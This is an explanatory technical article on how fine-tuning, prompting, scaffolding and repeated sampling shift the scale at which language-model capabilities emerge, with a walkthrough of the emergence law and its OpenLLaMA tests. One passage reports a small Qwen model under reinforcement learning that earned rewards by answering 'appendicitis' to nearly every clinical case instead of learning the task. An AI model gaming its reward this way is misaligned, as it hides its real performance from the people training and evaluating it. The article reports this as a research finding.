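# How fine-tuning, scaffolding and elicitation change the scale at which AI capabilities appear

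## Background: scale, emergence and the way a model is tested

In research on large language models, emergence is a pattern in which models score at chance on a task up to some scale and clearly above chance beyond it. This makes it hard to forecast what future models will do, because chance scores give no trend to extend. The pattern also depends on how models are tested. A model can fail a task when it is only prompted, but pass the same task after a little further training, with better tools or with the question in another format.

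### Pretraining, loss and compute

Training a language model starts with pretraining. Developers split a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the model assign a probability to every possible next token at each position. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The resulting model, before any further training, is called a base model.

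Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, averaged over the text and measured in nats. A loss of 2.2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 11% on the correct token, and a loss of 2.0 to about 13.5%. Lower is better, and models with only slightly different losses can be quite different.

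Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in pretraining, counted in FLOP. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) estimates it as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens therefore took about 4.2 × 10²² FLOP.

Loss falls smoothly as scale grows. For a fixed amount of training data, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, write the relation as L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where N is model size, L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model gets, and N₀ and α are constants fitted to data. A developer can fit such a curve to small models and use it to predict the loss of a large one with fair accuracy.

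### Emergent abilities

Scores on particular tasks do not always improve smoothly with scale. Researchers mostly tested the base models of the early 2020s by few-shot prompting, in which they put a few solved examples in the prompt, added an unsolved one and let the model continue the text, with no change to its weights. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of tasks on which few-shot scores stayed near random over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply. It defined an ability as emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". On a set of arithmetic problems such as three-digit addition, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 series stayed close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and those of Google's LaMDA series until about 10²³.

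A chance score can mislead researchers about what a larger model could do. The largest GPT-3 model, trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected the architecture and suggested a different kind of network. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with the same general design and about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training.

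Studies in this literature often use two benchmarks, MMLU and GSM8K. MMLU consists of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from history to law and computer science, so random guessing scores 25% on average. It tests knowledge of the world and the ability to answer in multiple-choice form. GSM8K consists of multi-step arithmetic word problems, and the model has to produce the final number itself. Random guessing scores close to zero, though Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, point out that always giving the most common answer in the training set scores 2.6%. Both benchmarks are easy for current models.

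To speak of a threshold exactly, one needs a curve. Snell and colleagues fit a bent line to the scores of a model series:

Score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

The score stays at the floor B while the pretraining loss L is above E, and rises with slope A once the loss drops below E. E is the point of emergence, the scale at which scores first rise above chance. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use the same shape with the logarithm of training compute on the horizontal axis.

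Pretraining loss tracks benchmark scores more consistently than model size does. Du and colleagues pretrained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same corpus, and found that models with equal loss scored alike on twelve datasets regardless of size. Scores on eight of the datasets improved from the start. Scores on the other four, MMLU, GSM8K and two Chinese-language counterparts, stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose. This threshold does not apply to other model series, because loss depends on the corpus and on how the developer splits text into tokens.

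A model's random starting weights can also affect whether and when it learns a skill. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined small models from the open Pythia series, with ten at each size that differed only in their random starting weights. On a simple repetition task, some of the smallest models never succeeded, while all ten did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. The successful models learned the task at widely varying points in training, with larger models learning it earlier on average. A threshold measured from a single training run therefore depends partly on chance, at least for narrow skills in small models.

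### Is the jump in the model or in the metric?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the abruptness comes from all-or-nothing grading. For example, three models of increasing size might get each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If only a fully correct answer counts, and the digits are independent, the models score those probabilities to the fifth power, or 3%, 17% and 59%. Counting wrong digits instead gives averages of 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, which fall in a straight line. Small test sets add to the apparent abruptness, because a model that answers one question in a thousand correctly will probably score zero on a hundred questions.

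The GPT-3 family behaved as this account predicts. On two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, the jump disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues scored answers by the number of wrong tokens. When they added more test questions, even the small models gave exact answers more often than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, they found that more than 92% of the abilities others had labelled emergent appeared under just two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. This share is meaningful because BIG-Bench often applies several metrics to one task, rather than grading nearly everything in those two ways. They wrote that some published cases are mirages, but that nothing in their work shows that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

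Results on MMLU are evidence against this objection. Each answer is a single letter, so errors do not compound over a long string. Du and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong grading with the probability that the model gives to the correct letter, and the scores still stayed flat until the loss reached the same threshold. They also tried the Brier score, the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the truth. It improved earlier, as the models became less confident in wrong answers, but before the threshold they did no better than 0.75, the score a model gets by spreading its probability evenly over four options. Snell and colleagues likewise found a jump under a log-probability metric on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. In an analysis of 56 base models, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues saw the Brier score on MMLU improve sharply between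 10²² and 10²³ FLOP.

The choice of metric explains the arithmetic cases well but the MMLU case badly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, raises the question of whether an ability that is abrupt on a binary metric and smooth on a finer one should count as emergent at all. For forecasting, that label matters less than knowing how to convert the smooth metric into the score of interest, because the smooth metric is not useful otherwise. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that the loss on correct answers can improve while accuracy stays at chance, and that this did not let them predict when accuracy would change. Often the score of interest really is all-or-nothing, such as whether a program runs.

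### A threshold belongs to a series, a task and a test

The argument over metrics is about how to grade a given set of outputs. A tester can also change how a model produces its outputs, which shifts the scale at which an ability appears. Wei and colleagues warned that this scale is "not an immutable property of the ability", thinking mainly of better training data and methods. It also depends on the test method, as well as on the model series and the task.

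van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, build this into their definition of a benchmark, which is a set of problems plus a protocol that fixes the prompt format and the way of sampling answers. They tested Delphi, an open series of pretrained models, on GSM8K. Unaided, the models stayed at the noise floor until 10²² FLOP. When the prompt contained a worked solution with a random half of its words blanked out, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upward scored above 7%, at roughly a thousandth of the compute. A hint of that kind gives away part of the answer, so the lower threshold says little about what the small models could do alone. It does show how far a protocol can shift the curve with the models and the problems unchanged.

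To illustrate the forecasting problem, suppose we test each of five models from one series twice on the same four-option multiple-choice test, once with a five-example prompt and once after brief fine-tuning on similar questions.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Five-example prompt | After brief fine-tuning | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 10²¹ | 25% | 37% | 12 |
| 10²² | 25% | 49% | 24 |
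| 10²³ | 45% | 61% | 16 |
| 10²⁴ | 65% | 73% | 8 |

The point of emergence is 10²² FLOP under prompting and 10²⁰ after fine-tuning, which is 100 times less compute. A forecaster who had only the three smallest models and only prompted them would see three scores of 25% and have no basis for predicting the jump. If the forecaster fine-tuned them instead, the scores would rise steadily by 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute. In this example, the elicitation gap, which is the difference between the two methods' scores, is widest just before prompting starts to work, so prompted scores are most misleading there.

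### Ways of getting more out of a model

Elicitation covers any effort after pretraining to get the best performance a model can give on a task. Four kinds matter most here.

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a relatively small dataset, often examples of the task itself. It changes the model's weights but takes little compute. For multiple-choice questions, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained models on about 30 million tokens, repeated three times. For a model pretrained on a trillion tokens, that adds less than a ten-thousandth to what it has already processed. Such training makes capabilities emerge in smaller models.

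Prompting changes the model's input but not its weights. The tester may add solved examples, reword the instructions, lay out the answer options differently or ask the model to write out its intermediate steps before answering.

Scaffolding is the program around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps, so that it acts as an agent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this program a harness and describes it as code that constructs prompts, calls external tools, keeps track of state and loops through reasoning, acting and observing. A model in a scaffold can run the program it has just written, read the error message and try again, which it could not do in a single reply.

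Repeated sampling means asking a model the same question many times. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a 1% chance on every problem, its pass@1 is 1% and its pass@100 is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If another model always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the rest, both figures are 1%, so a single-attempt score cannot distinguish the two models. A high pass@k is useful in practice only when something, such as a unit test or a proof checker, can pick out the correct attempt. On four-option questions it is nearly worthless, because ten random guesses include the right letter 94% of the time.

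### Untuned behaviour, latent capability and new learning

A low score under ordinary prompting describes a model's untuned behaviour, meaning what it does with no training aimed at the task. "Untuned" is a matter of degree, because since late 2023 the developers of some base models have mixed instructions and question-answering material into pretraining. A latent capability is one that the simple test does not show but modest elicitation brings out. A newly taught ability comes from the additional training itself. With enough of that training, a developer could teach a weak model a great deal, and at the extreme, elicitation is the same as further pretraining.

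To interpret a fine-tuned score, a forecaster needs to know whether the model already had the ability or learned it during fine-tuning. The amount of training alone doesn't settle this, because a few dozen examples can teach a model the names of ten invented people, which it didn't know before. On MMLU, however, a large gain from a few hundred practice questions must draw mostly on knowledge the model already had, since so few questions cannot contain the facts of 57 subjects. The training supplies the habit of picking a letter. GSM8K is harder to judge because worked solutions may teach a method of reasoning as well as a format. Snell and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on both benchmarks, left open whether the training speeds up a change inside the model that more pretraining would have produced anyway or only brings out existing abilities.

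## Fine-tuning experiments: how far the point of emergence moves

Two 2024 studies measured how far fine-tuning moves the scale at which models start to score above chance. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned one model series at many stages of pretraining. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned 56 finished models from many developers, all on the same task-relevant data. Both studies found that fine-tuning moved the threshold to much weaker models, in most cases by more than a factor of ten in training compute.

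### One model series, tested throughout pretraining

Snell and colleagues used OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's early LLaMA models, in sizes of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. OpenLLaMA's developers trained each model on about a trillion tokens and published checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). For each checkpoint, Snell and colleagues compared few-shot prompting with full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. They used the benchmarks MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, the last of which tests judgements of whether English sentences are grammatical. The GSM8K training examples included worked solutions, so fine-tuning trained the models to write out their reasoning as well as the answer.

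They plotted the scores against pretraining loss instead of compute or parameter count, because Du and colleagues had found that models with equal loss get similar scores whatever their size. This also saves much compute, since successive checkpoints from a single run can replace a series of separately trained models.

After fine-tuning, the scores still followed a bent line, but the bend appeared at a higher loss, and so in weaker models. On all four tasks, checkpoints of different sizes with the same loss had similar scores after fine-tuning. The size of the shift therefore depended on how well a model predicted text and very little on its number of parameters.

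With prompting, the point of emergence was at a loss of 1.98 nats for GSM8K, 1.83 for both CommonsenseQA and CoLA, and 1.81 for MMLU. The 3B model passed this point only on GSM8K, where its last few checkpoints still scored below 3%.

The checkpoints give a rough lower bound on the shift in compute. On CommonsenseQA, the 3B model was still at chance under prompting after a trillion tokens. With fine-tuning on the full training set, its checkpoint from 42 billion tokens was already well above chance, so fine-tuning reduced the training compute needed to exceed chance by a factor of at least 24. On CoLA, the earliest checkpoint, at 10 billion tokens, was already above chance after fine-tuning, so the factor is at least 100.

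These figures apply to fine-tuning on all the available data. Snell and colleagues also fine-tuned the 3B checkpoints on random subsets, down to a sixteenth of the MMLU data and a thirty-second of the GSM8K data. More data moved the bend further towards weak models. The smallest subsets that still produced a visible bend within the 3B run often had only a few hundred examples. A task therefore has a range of fine-tuned thresholds, one for each amount of data, with few-shot prompting at the low-data end. Snell and colleagues later fitted a formula, the emergence law, to this range to make forecasts.

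The same pattern appeared on a much harder task, the APPS collection of programming problems. With prompting, Meta's LLaMA 2 7B and 13B models solved 0.04% of the problems and the 70B model solved 0.16%. Fine-tuning on APPS training problems again moved the bend towards weaker models. This is useful evidence because these models were larger and the task needs long, exact answers instead of a letter or a number.

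Loss works as a common scale only when the models are otherwise similar, like the OpenLLaMA checkpoints, which share an architecture, a corpus and a training objective. For *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) made 50 variants of a one-billion-parameter model with different objectives, data mixes and filters, and fine-tuned each on question answering and commonsense tasks. In more than 60% of pairs, the variant with the lower perplexity (the exponential of the loss) did not perform better after fine-tuning, which is worse than chance. Some of the variants had learned to fill in deleted passages, a skill that ordinary perplexity does not measure. When Zeng and colleagues computed perplexity on deleted passages instead, the variant with the lower perplexity performed better in 61% to 70% of pairs.

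Loss predicts performance after fine-tuning better when models differ widely in scale. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuned 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks. For base models, the ranking by perplexity before fine-tuning agreed well with the ranking by score afterwards. The average Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings, was 0.78, which means that about 89% of pairs were in the same order in both. For instruction-tuned models it was only 0.51. A loss threshold in nats is therefore reliable within a series like OpenLLaMA but poor for comparing models of similar size from two developers.

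### Changing the weights and changing the prompt

Snell and colleagues also asked which kinds of adaptation move the threshold, using MMLU and all the OpenLLaMA checkpoints. One was low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. It leaves each original weight matrix W as it is and trains a small correction to it:

W′ = W + s · BA

Here s is a fixed scaling factor, B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. Their shared inner dimension is the rank. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning trains 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 1 trains only 8,000. At rank 1, the correction depends on only one direction in the layer's input and changes the layer's output along only one direction.

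LoRA moved the MMLU threshold about as far as full fine-tuning did at every rank tested, from 64 down to 1. The other two methods, prefix tuning and few-shot prompting, did not change the weights, and neither moved the threshold meaningfully. In prefix tuning, an optimiser learns a short run of vectors, eight in this case, which the model processes as though they came before the prompt. The vectors work like a prompt but don't have to correspond to real words. Prefix tuning raised the scores of models already past the threshold, but weaker models stayed at chance. The few-shot test compared prompts with no solved examples to prompts with five.

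Snell and colleagues concluded that a change to the weights may be necessary. The contrast is striking, but it rests on one benchmark and fairly weak versions of the alternatives. Training became unstable when they tried to give prefix tuning more capacity, so a better optimiser might have improved its results. They also did not try prompts with hundreds or thousands of examples, which they thought might produce more of a shift. The success of rank 1 shows that a very small change to each matrix was enough. This fits the idea that the models already had most of what they needed, but does not prove it.

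This matters for anyone who can test a model only by prompting it. On MMLU, they would have measured the weaker OpenLLaMA checkpoints at chance, while someone with access to the weights could have fine-tuned them to score above chance with little effort.

### The same practice for 56 models

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead began by asking why newer base models were so much better than older ones at the same compute. From late 2023, developers began to report pretraining choices that prepare a model for benchmarks. The Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo teams mixed instruction data into pretraining. The StableLM 2 team rewrote some of its data to look more like question answering, and the Gemma and Llama 3 teams used benchmark results to choose their data mix. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call all of these practices "training on the test task". This differs from leakage because the model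 practises a kind of question without having seen the actual test items.

They split the 56 models, which ranged from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, at November 2023, and fitted this regression:

A = α · max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε

The first term is the same bent line as before, now as a function of pretraining compute C. Its slope is α, and it bends at the point of emergence cₑ. A is accuracy, r is the score from random guessing, and ε is noise. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the rest, so θ is the average lead of the newer models at equal compute.

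Under the standard five-example prompt, the newer models' lead, θ, was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all the models on the same data and retested them. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 maths problems with solutions for GSM8K. The lead shrank to almost nothing on both benchmarks and was no longer statistically significant. Many older models that had scored at chance gained ten points or more, while the newer ones improved little.

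The newer models' remaining lead is not significant on either benchmark, but the estimate is less precise for GSM8K than for MMLU. In a companion regression with a more flexible curve for compute, the lead was −0.4 points on MMLU, with a standard error of 0.9, and 0.0 points on GSM8K, with a standard error of 3.2. The GSM8K data are therefore still compatible with a real advantage of up to about six points for the newer models, which is well below 19.

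The result held when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues moved the cutoff date by two months in either direction, and when they gave the newer models the best learning rate from a search but left the older models at the default. They also grouped models by training language instead of date. Models trained on English and Chinese led those trained mainly on English by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, and that lead also vanished after fine-tuning.

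The researchers refitted the regression at successive stages of fine-tuning, using only the older models, which had the least task data in pretraining. Before any fine-tuning, MMLU scores rose above chance at about 10²² FLOP, the scale of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, they rose above chance at about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the scale of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model and about 17 times less compute. The point of emergence for GSM8K moved similarly.

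The scores also became easier to extrapolate. Before fine-tuning, a straight line fitted to MMLU accuracy against the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.63). After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, it explained 95%. The better fit helps forecasters, although some of the improvement follows directly from the shift in the point of emergence. A straight line fits badly when half of the models are on the flat part of the curve, and it fits better once nearly all of them are on the slope.

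The factor of 17 is less precise than it looks, because it comes from a curve fitted across several model families with one training run per model. The chance effects of starting weights that Baherwani and colleagues found could therefore have changed it. The broader finding, a shift of more than tenfold that grows with the amount of practice, agrees with the OpenLLaMA experiments by Snell and colleagues, which used different models and training data.

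### Task data inside pretraining

Developers rarely publish their full pretraining data, so the evidence for what explains the newer models' lead is indirect. To test the explanation, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried to recreate the lead by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the task data for one pass and comparing them with the untouched originals. The copies led by slightly more than the newer models had, and the lead disappeared once both groups received the full fine-tuning. They also trained a classifier to tell older models from newer ones using only compute and GSM8K score, and it was right 74% of the time. When the older models were first trained on 64,000 examples, its accuracy dropped to 52.5%, close to guessing.

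*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a more direct experiment with a small model. The model's developers ran the final phase of pretraining twice from the same checkpoint, changing only whether 7% of the data was instruction data. Including it raised the MMLU score by about 7 points, with comparable gains on GSM8K and on HumanEval, a programming test. This gain probably matches the 7-point lead above by coincidence, since it comes from a single small model and the lead is an average over dozens. The experiment does show that a modest share of task data near the end of pretraining can produce a lead of that size.

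A threshold measured by prompting therefore depends on what the developer included in the pretraining data. When prompted, all the Pythia models scored at chance on MMLU, so a forecaster could not have told whether scaling them up would help. The Qwen 1.5 series, which had instruction data in its pretraining, looked far better than both Pythia and Llama 2. After equal fine-tuning on the task, the three families followed much the same trend. Across all 56 models, this fine-tuning also cut the apparent progress since November 2023, measured as the gain in the best score for a given amount of compute, to about a sixth of its original size.

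Newer models as a group do better for their compute, but individual models can still cross the prompted threshold late. *SmolLM2* (2025), a report on a 1.7-billion-parameter model by the company Hugging Face, shows the model's MMLU score rising above chance in the multiple-choice format only after 6 trillion training tokens. That is about 6 × 10²² FLOP, several times the threshold that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated for older models.

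If fine-tuning improves a model by only two points, its developers may have already trained it on that kind of task. In that case, the elicitation gap has closed for that task but may remain wide for tasks the model wasn't prepared for. The small gains of newer models on MMLU therefore don't show that simple tests are now enough in general, because MMLU uses one of the formats models are trained on most heavily.

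### Overlap, answer formats and lucky guesses

Fine-tuning can raise a benchmark score without much improving the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, most obviously when the training data overlaps with the test. MMLU has no proper training set, so Snell and colleagues trained on its test questions and scored the models on its validation questions. Both sets cover the same 57 subjects, so a fact from one could help with the other. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had less of this problem because their training data came from other benchmarks and consisted largely of reading comprehension, which can teach a model little about subjects such as college chemistry. Training on this data still moved the threshold by more than a factor of ten, so overlap cannot be the main cause of the shift on MMLU.

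A model can also gain easy points by learning base rates, such as which answer is most common. Snell and colleagues noticed that fine-tuning raised the flat part of the curve as well as moving the bend, and they attributed most of that rise to base rates. They added a separate term for it, so that a higher floor would not count as emergence. This is reasonable because guessing the most common answer helps weak and strong checkpoints equally, which raises the floor but does not make scores climb as the loss falls.

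Gains from learning a benchmark's answer conventions are harder to separate from gains in capability. *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning* (2026) tests whether models can work out which functions in a program call which others. Its developers fine-tuned three Qwen2.5-Coder models with LoRA on 8,454 programs. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 65.1 out of 100. Without any fine-tuning, GPT-5.4 scored 60.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 64.5, and only Claude Opus 4.6, at 72.9, scored higher than the small model. An analysis of the errors showed that much of the small models' gain came from learning how the benchmark labels things. The larger models made fewer labelling mistakes and gained less. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's lead over GPT-5.4 therefore reflects practice with the benchmark's conventions rather than a better understanding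 of code.

Format probably also explains part of the lead that newer models kept after the adjustment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who retested their fine-tuned models on five harder benchmarks. The lead vanished on GPQA and MuSR and was no longer significant on BBH. It fell by only 19% on MMLU-Pro and 33% on the hardest MATH problems, and stayed significant on both. MMLU-Pro offers ten options per question, while the practice questions mostly had four. When the researchers removed six wrong options from each question, the remaining lead fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. They suspect a similar mismatch on MATH, whose problems contain more typeset equations than the practice data, but they did not test this, and the newer models may simply be better at hard mathematics.

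More fine-tuning does not always help, either. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) reports that Llama 3 models improved as the training set grew from 60 to 240 examples and then often got worse. The decline was sharper when the examples covered facts that the model had barely mastered. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that Qwen 2 and four other models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, lost accuracy at the standard learning rate, so they had to lower it. Snell and colleagues mostly avoided the problem by stopping each run when its loss on held-out examples stopped improving. A fine-tuned score is thus a lower bound on what a model can do, and after a careless run the model can score lower than it does with prompting alone.

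### Newer models and other kinds of training

Later studies have repeated the central comparison on newer models. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) replaces fine-tuning on example answers with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward. The model first trains on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the format. It then trains on the benchmark's own questions without the answers, and earns a reward whenever its reply matches the one it gives most often to that question.

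The base models improved a lot. On a benchmark of clinical cases, where the model has to name the illness from a patient's record, Google's Gemma 3 with one billion parameters went from 21.9%, which is worse than guessing, to 42.3%. Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters reached about the level of the doctors in the original benchmark study. These models date from 2025, but their developers are unlikely to have trained them specifically for this task. The result supports the view that the gap closes only on tasks for which developers have trained their models specifically.

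Little of this gain seems to come from training on the test questions themselves. Wang and Heckel trained on one half of MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and tested on the other, and the scores on the two halves were nearly the same. Without the single solved example, one small Qwen model answered "appendicitis" on 99.93% of the clinical cases and scored 25%. It had learned to earn rewards easily by agreeing with itself and had learned nothing about medicine.

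They also applied the procedure to models that other groups had already fine-tuned for mathematics. In published results, these models had scored an average of 27 points higher than their base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. After all the models, including the base, went through the same procedure, that lead almost disappeared. A Llama 3.2 variant with 3 billion parameters rose from 0.6% to 40.5% on MATH500, while its specially trained counterpart fell from 50.0% to 46.3%. The starting scores come from the original papers, so test conditions may differ somewhat, but that could hardly explain a 40-point gain. A tester who saw only the 0.6% score would have placed the Llama variant below the threshold for the capability.

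Only the models trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger system, kept a consistent lead after the procedure. Such training seems to add something that practice on the format does not, so a large gain after fine-tuning can come from either.

The choice of training data also makes a large difference. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small maths model on 1,000 examples from each of four public collections, and its MATH500 accuracy varied by more than 16 points. A threshold measured with one collection would therefore differ from one measured with another, even for the same models and number of examples. With their reinforcement learning procedure, which trains on a single example, accuracy varied by less than one point depending on the example chosen. Evaluating a small Qwen3 model on GSM8K with this procedure took 6.6 times as long as a plain test, compared with 32 times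 for ordinary fine-tuning. The procedure works poorly for tasks such as programming, where correct answers can look so different from one another that agreement between answers is weak evidence that they are correct.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether benchmarks agree more on how models rank when every model is first fine-tuned on the benchmark's own training data. Without this fine-tuning, two benchmarks put a random pair of the 61 models in the same order about 76% of the time. With it, the figure rose to 88%, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Agreement would be expected to fall if fine-tuning mainly taught tricks specific to each test. The selection of benchmarks favours this result a little, because the study excluded six on which fine-tuning behaved oddly, for example by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models.

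Wang and Heckel compared finished models before and after fine-tuning, as did Zhang and colleagues, whereas Snell and colleagues traced a threshold along a single OpenLLaMA pretraining run. The first two studies show that fine-tuning still brings large gains in models from 2024 and 2025, but the 17-fold, 24-fold and larger shifts measured in the point of emergence all come from models trained before 2024.

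## Predicting a larger model's threshold from fine-tuned smaller models

Fine-tuning on more examples makes a capability emerge in weaker models, and the shift is regular enough to extrapolate. A developer whose models all score at chance when prompted can fine-tune them on smaller and smaller datasets, note the scale at which scores start to rise each time, and extend the trend down to the handful of examples in a prompt. Snell and colleagues expressed this trend as a formula, the emergence law, and checked its predictions against larger models. The predicted thresholds for prompted models were fairly accurate on four benchmarks, but only at two to four times the training compute of the models used for the fit, and small changes to the data behind the fit could make the predictions badly wrong.

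### How the emergence law works

The method starts from the same bent line as before, with floor B, slope A, pretraining loss L and point of emergence E:

Score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D, and Snell and colleagues found that this curve describes the movement well:

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

The constants k, α and C differ from task to task. When k is positive, more data moves the threshold to higher losses, and so to weaker models. Because log 1 = 0, C is the curve's threshold for a single example. Snell and colleagues generally got worse predictions when they used D instead of log D.

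No experiment measures E directly. A fine-tuning run yields only the loss of the checkpoint, the number of training examples and the score afterwards. Snell and colleagues therefore put the second formula inside the first and fitted everything together:

Score = A · max(k · (log D)^α + C − L, 0) + B

An optimiser searches for the values of A, B, k, α and C that minimise the squared error over all the runs. Runs with fewer examples get more weight, in inverse proportion to D, because they are closest to the prompted case. The formula uses the same slope A for every amount of data, which assumes that fine-tuning shifts the curve sideways without making it steeper. The fit can also include the small models' prompted scores, with an extra constant for the slightly higher floor that fine-tuning produces. Those scores are all near chance, but they show that the small models are still below the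 threshold. Including them improved the predictions only slightly.

To get the forecast, Snell and colleagues set D to the number of solved examples in the prompt, which was between five and seven on their four main benchmarks. This treats a prompt with five examples as if it were fine-tuning on five examples. The theory doesn't require this convention, but setting D to 1, or to twice the number of examples, gave similar predictions.

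### An example with invented numbers

As a made-up example, suppose a four-option test has a floor of 25% and a slope of 100 points per nat. The fit, with natural logarithms, gives k = 0.001, α = 3 and C = 1.80, and the strongest small model has a loss of 1.90.

| Examples (D) | Threshold E(D), nats | Score of the model with loss 1.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2.24 | 59% |
| 1,000 | 2.13 | 48% |
| 500 | 2.04 | 39% |
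| 250 | 1.97 | 32% |
| 5 (the prompt) | 1.80 | 25% |

The forecaster can observe the four fine-tuned scores but can't predict anything from the prompted score of 25% alone. The forecaster predicts that prompted models will start to score above chance when their loss falls to 1.80. A larger model with a loss of 1.70 should then score about 35% with the same five-example prompt.

The prediction is risky because it extrapolates from 250 examples down to 5. A different curve, with k = 0.13, α = 1 and C = 1.25, gives thresholds within 0.02 nats of the ones above for all four fine-tuning datasets. But at D = 5 it puts the threshold at 1.46 instead of 1.80, which would take a far larger model to reach. With noisy scores, it would be impossible to tell which curve is right.

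With fine-tuning on 60 examples, one curve puts the threshold at 1.87 and the other at 1.78. But the strongest small model, at 1.90, would score at chance in both cases, so the forecaster would need a better model to tell the curves apart. The smallest useful dataset therefore depends on the strongest model available, and a forecast needs both small datasets and late checkpoints.

### Tests on OpenLLaMA

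Snell and colleagues fitted the law only to the 3B OpenLLaMA model and used the 7B and 13B models to check its predictions. For each benchmark, they fine-tuned between six and nine checkpoints of the 3B model on the full dataset and on two random subsets of each smaller size. They defined the true threshold as the point where a line fitted to the prompted scores of all three models bends.

| Benchmark | Predicted threshold (nats) | True threshold (nats) | Error (nats) | Longest lead in compute |
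|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 0.041 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 0.022 | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 0.064 | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 0.003 | 1.9 times |

All four predictions had errors below 0.1 nats, the researchers' criterion for success. On CoLA, the predicted loss was too low, so a forecaster would have expected the ability to first appear in stronger models than it did. For a dangerous capability, a late forecast like this is worse than an early one. The forecasts for the other three benchmarks were slightly early.

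The uncertainty estimates did less well. Snell and colleagues sampled many sets of constants that fitted the data and reported the range containing the middle 90% of the resulting predictions. The range was 1.825 to 1.869 for MMLU and 1.712 to 1.804 for CoLA, and neither contained the true value. Resampling the data instead of the constants gave similar ranges that missed on the same two benchmarks. Four tasks are too few to judge calibration properly, but 90% intervals should miss less often than two times in four.

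To find the longest lead, they removed the late 3B checkpoints one by one until the predictions failed. The lead is the compute of the earliest checkpoint past the true threshold, divided by the compute of the strongest checkpoint in the fit. On MMLU, these were about 5 × 10²² and 10²² FLOP. At the longest leads, the errors were 0.076 nats on MMLU, 0.044 on GSM8K, 0.026 on CoLA and 0.003 on CommonsenseQA. The GSM8K result involves some luck, because a fit that included one more checkpoint missed by 0.110 nats and counted as a failure.

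The law also correctly predicted which of two pretraining corpora would lead to a higher threshold loss. OpenLLaMA has two versions, which its developers trained on different corpora with mostly the same settings. Snell and colleagues put both versions on a common scale by measuring their loss on held-out text from C4, a public web corpus. Using only the 3B checkpoints, they predicted MMLU thresholds of 2.254 nats for the first version and 2.311 for the second. The true values were 2.226 and 2.318. The higher threshold loss suggests that the second version's data were better.

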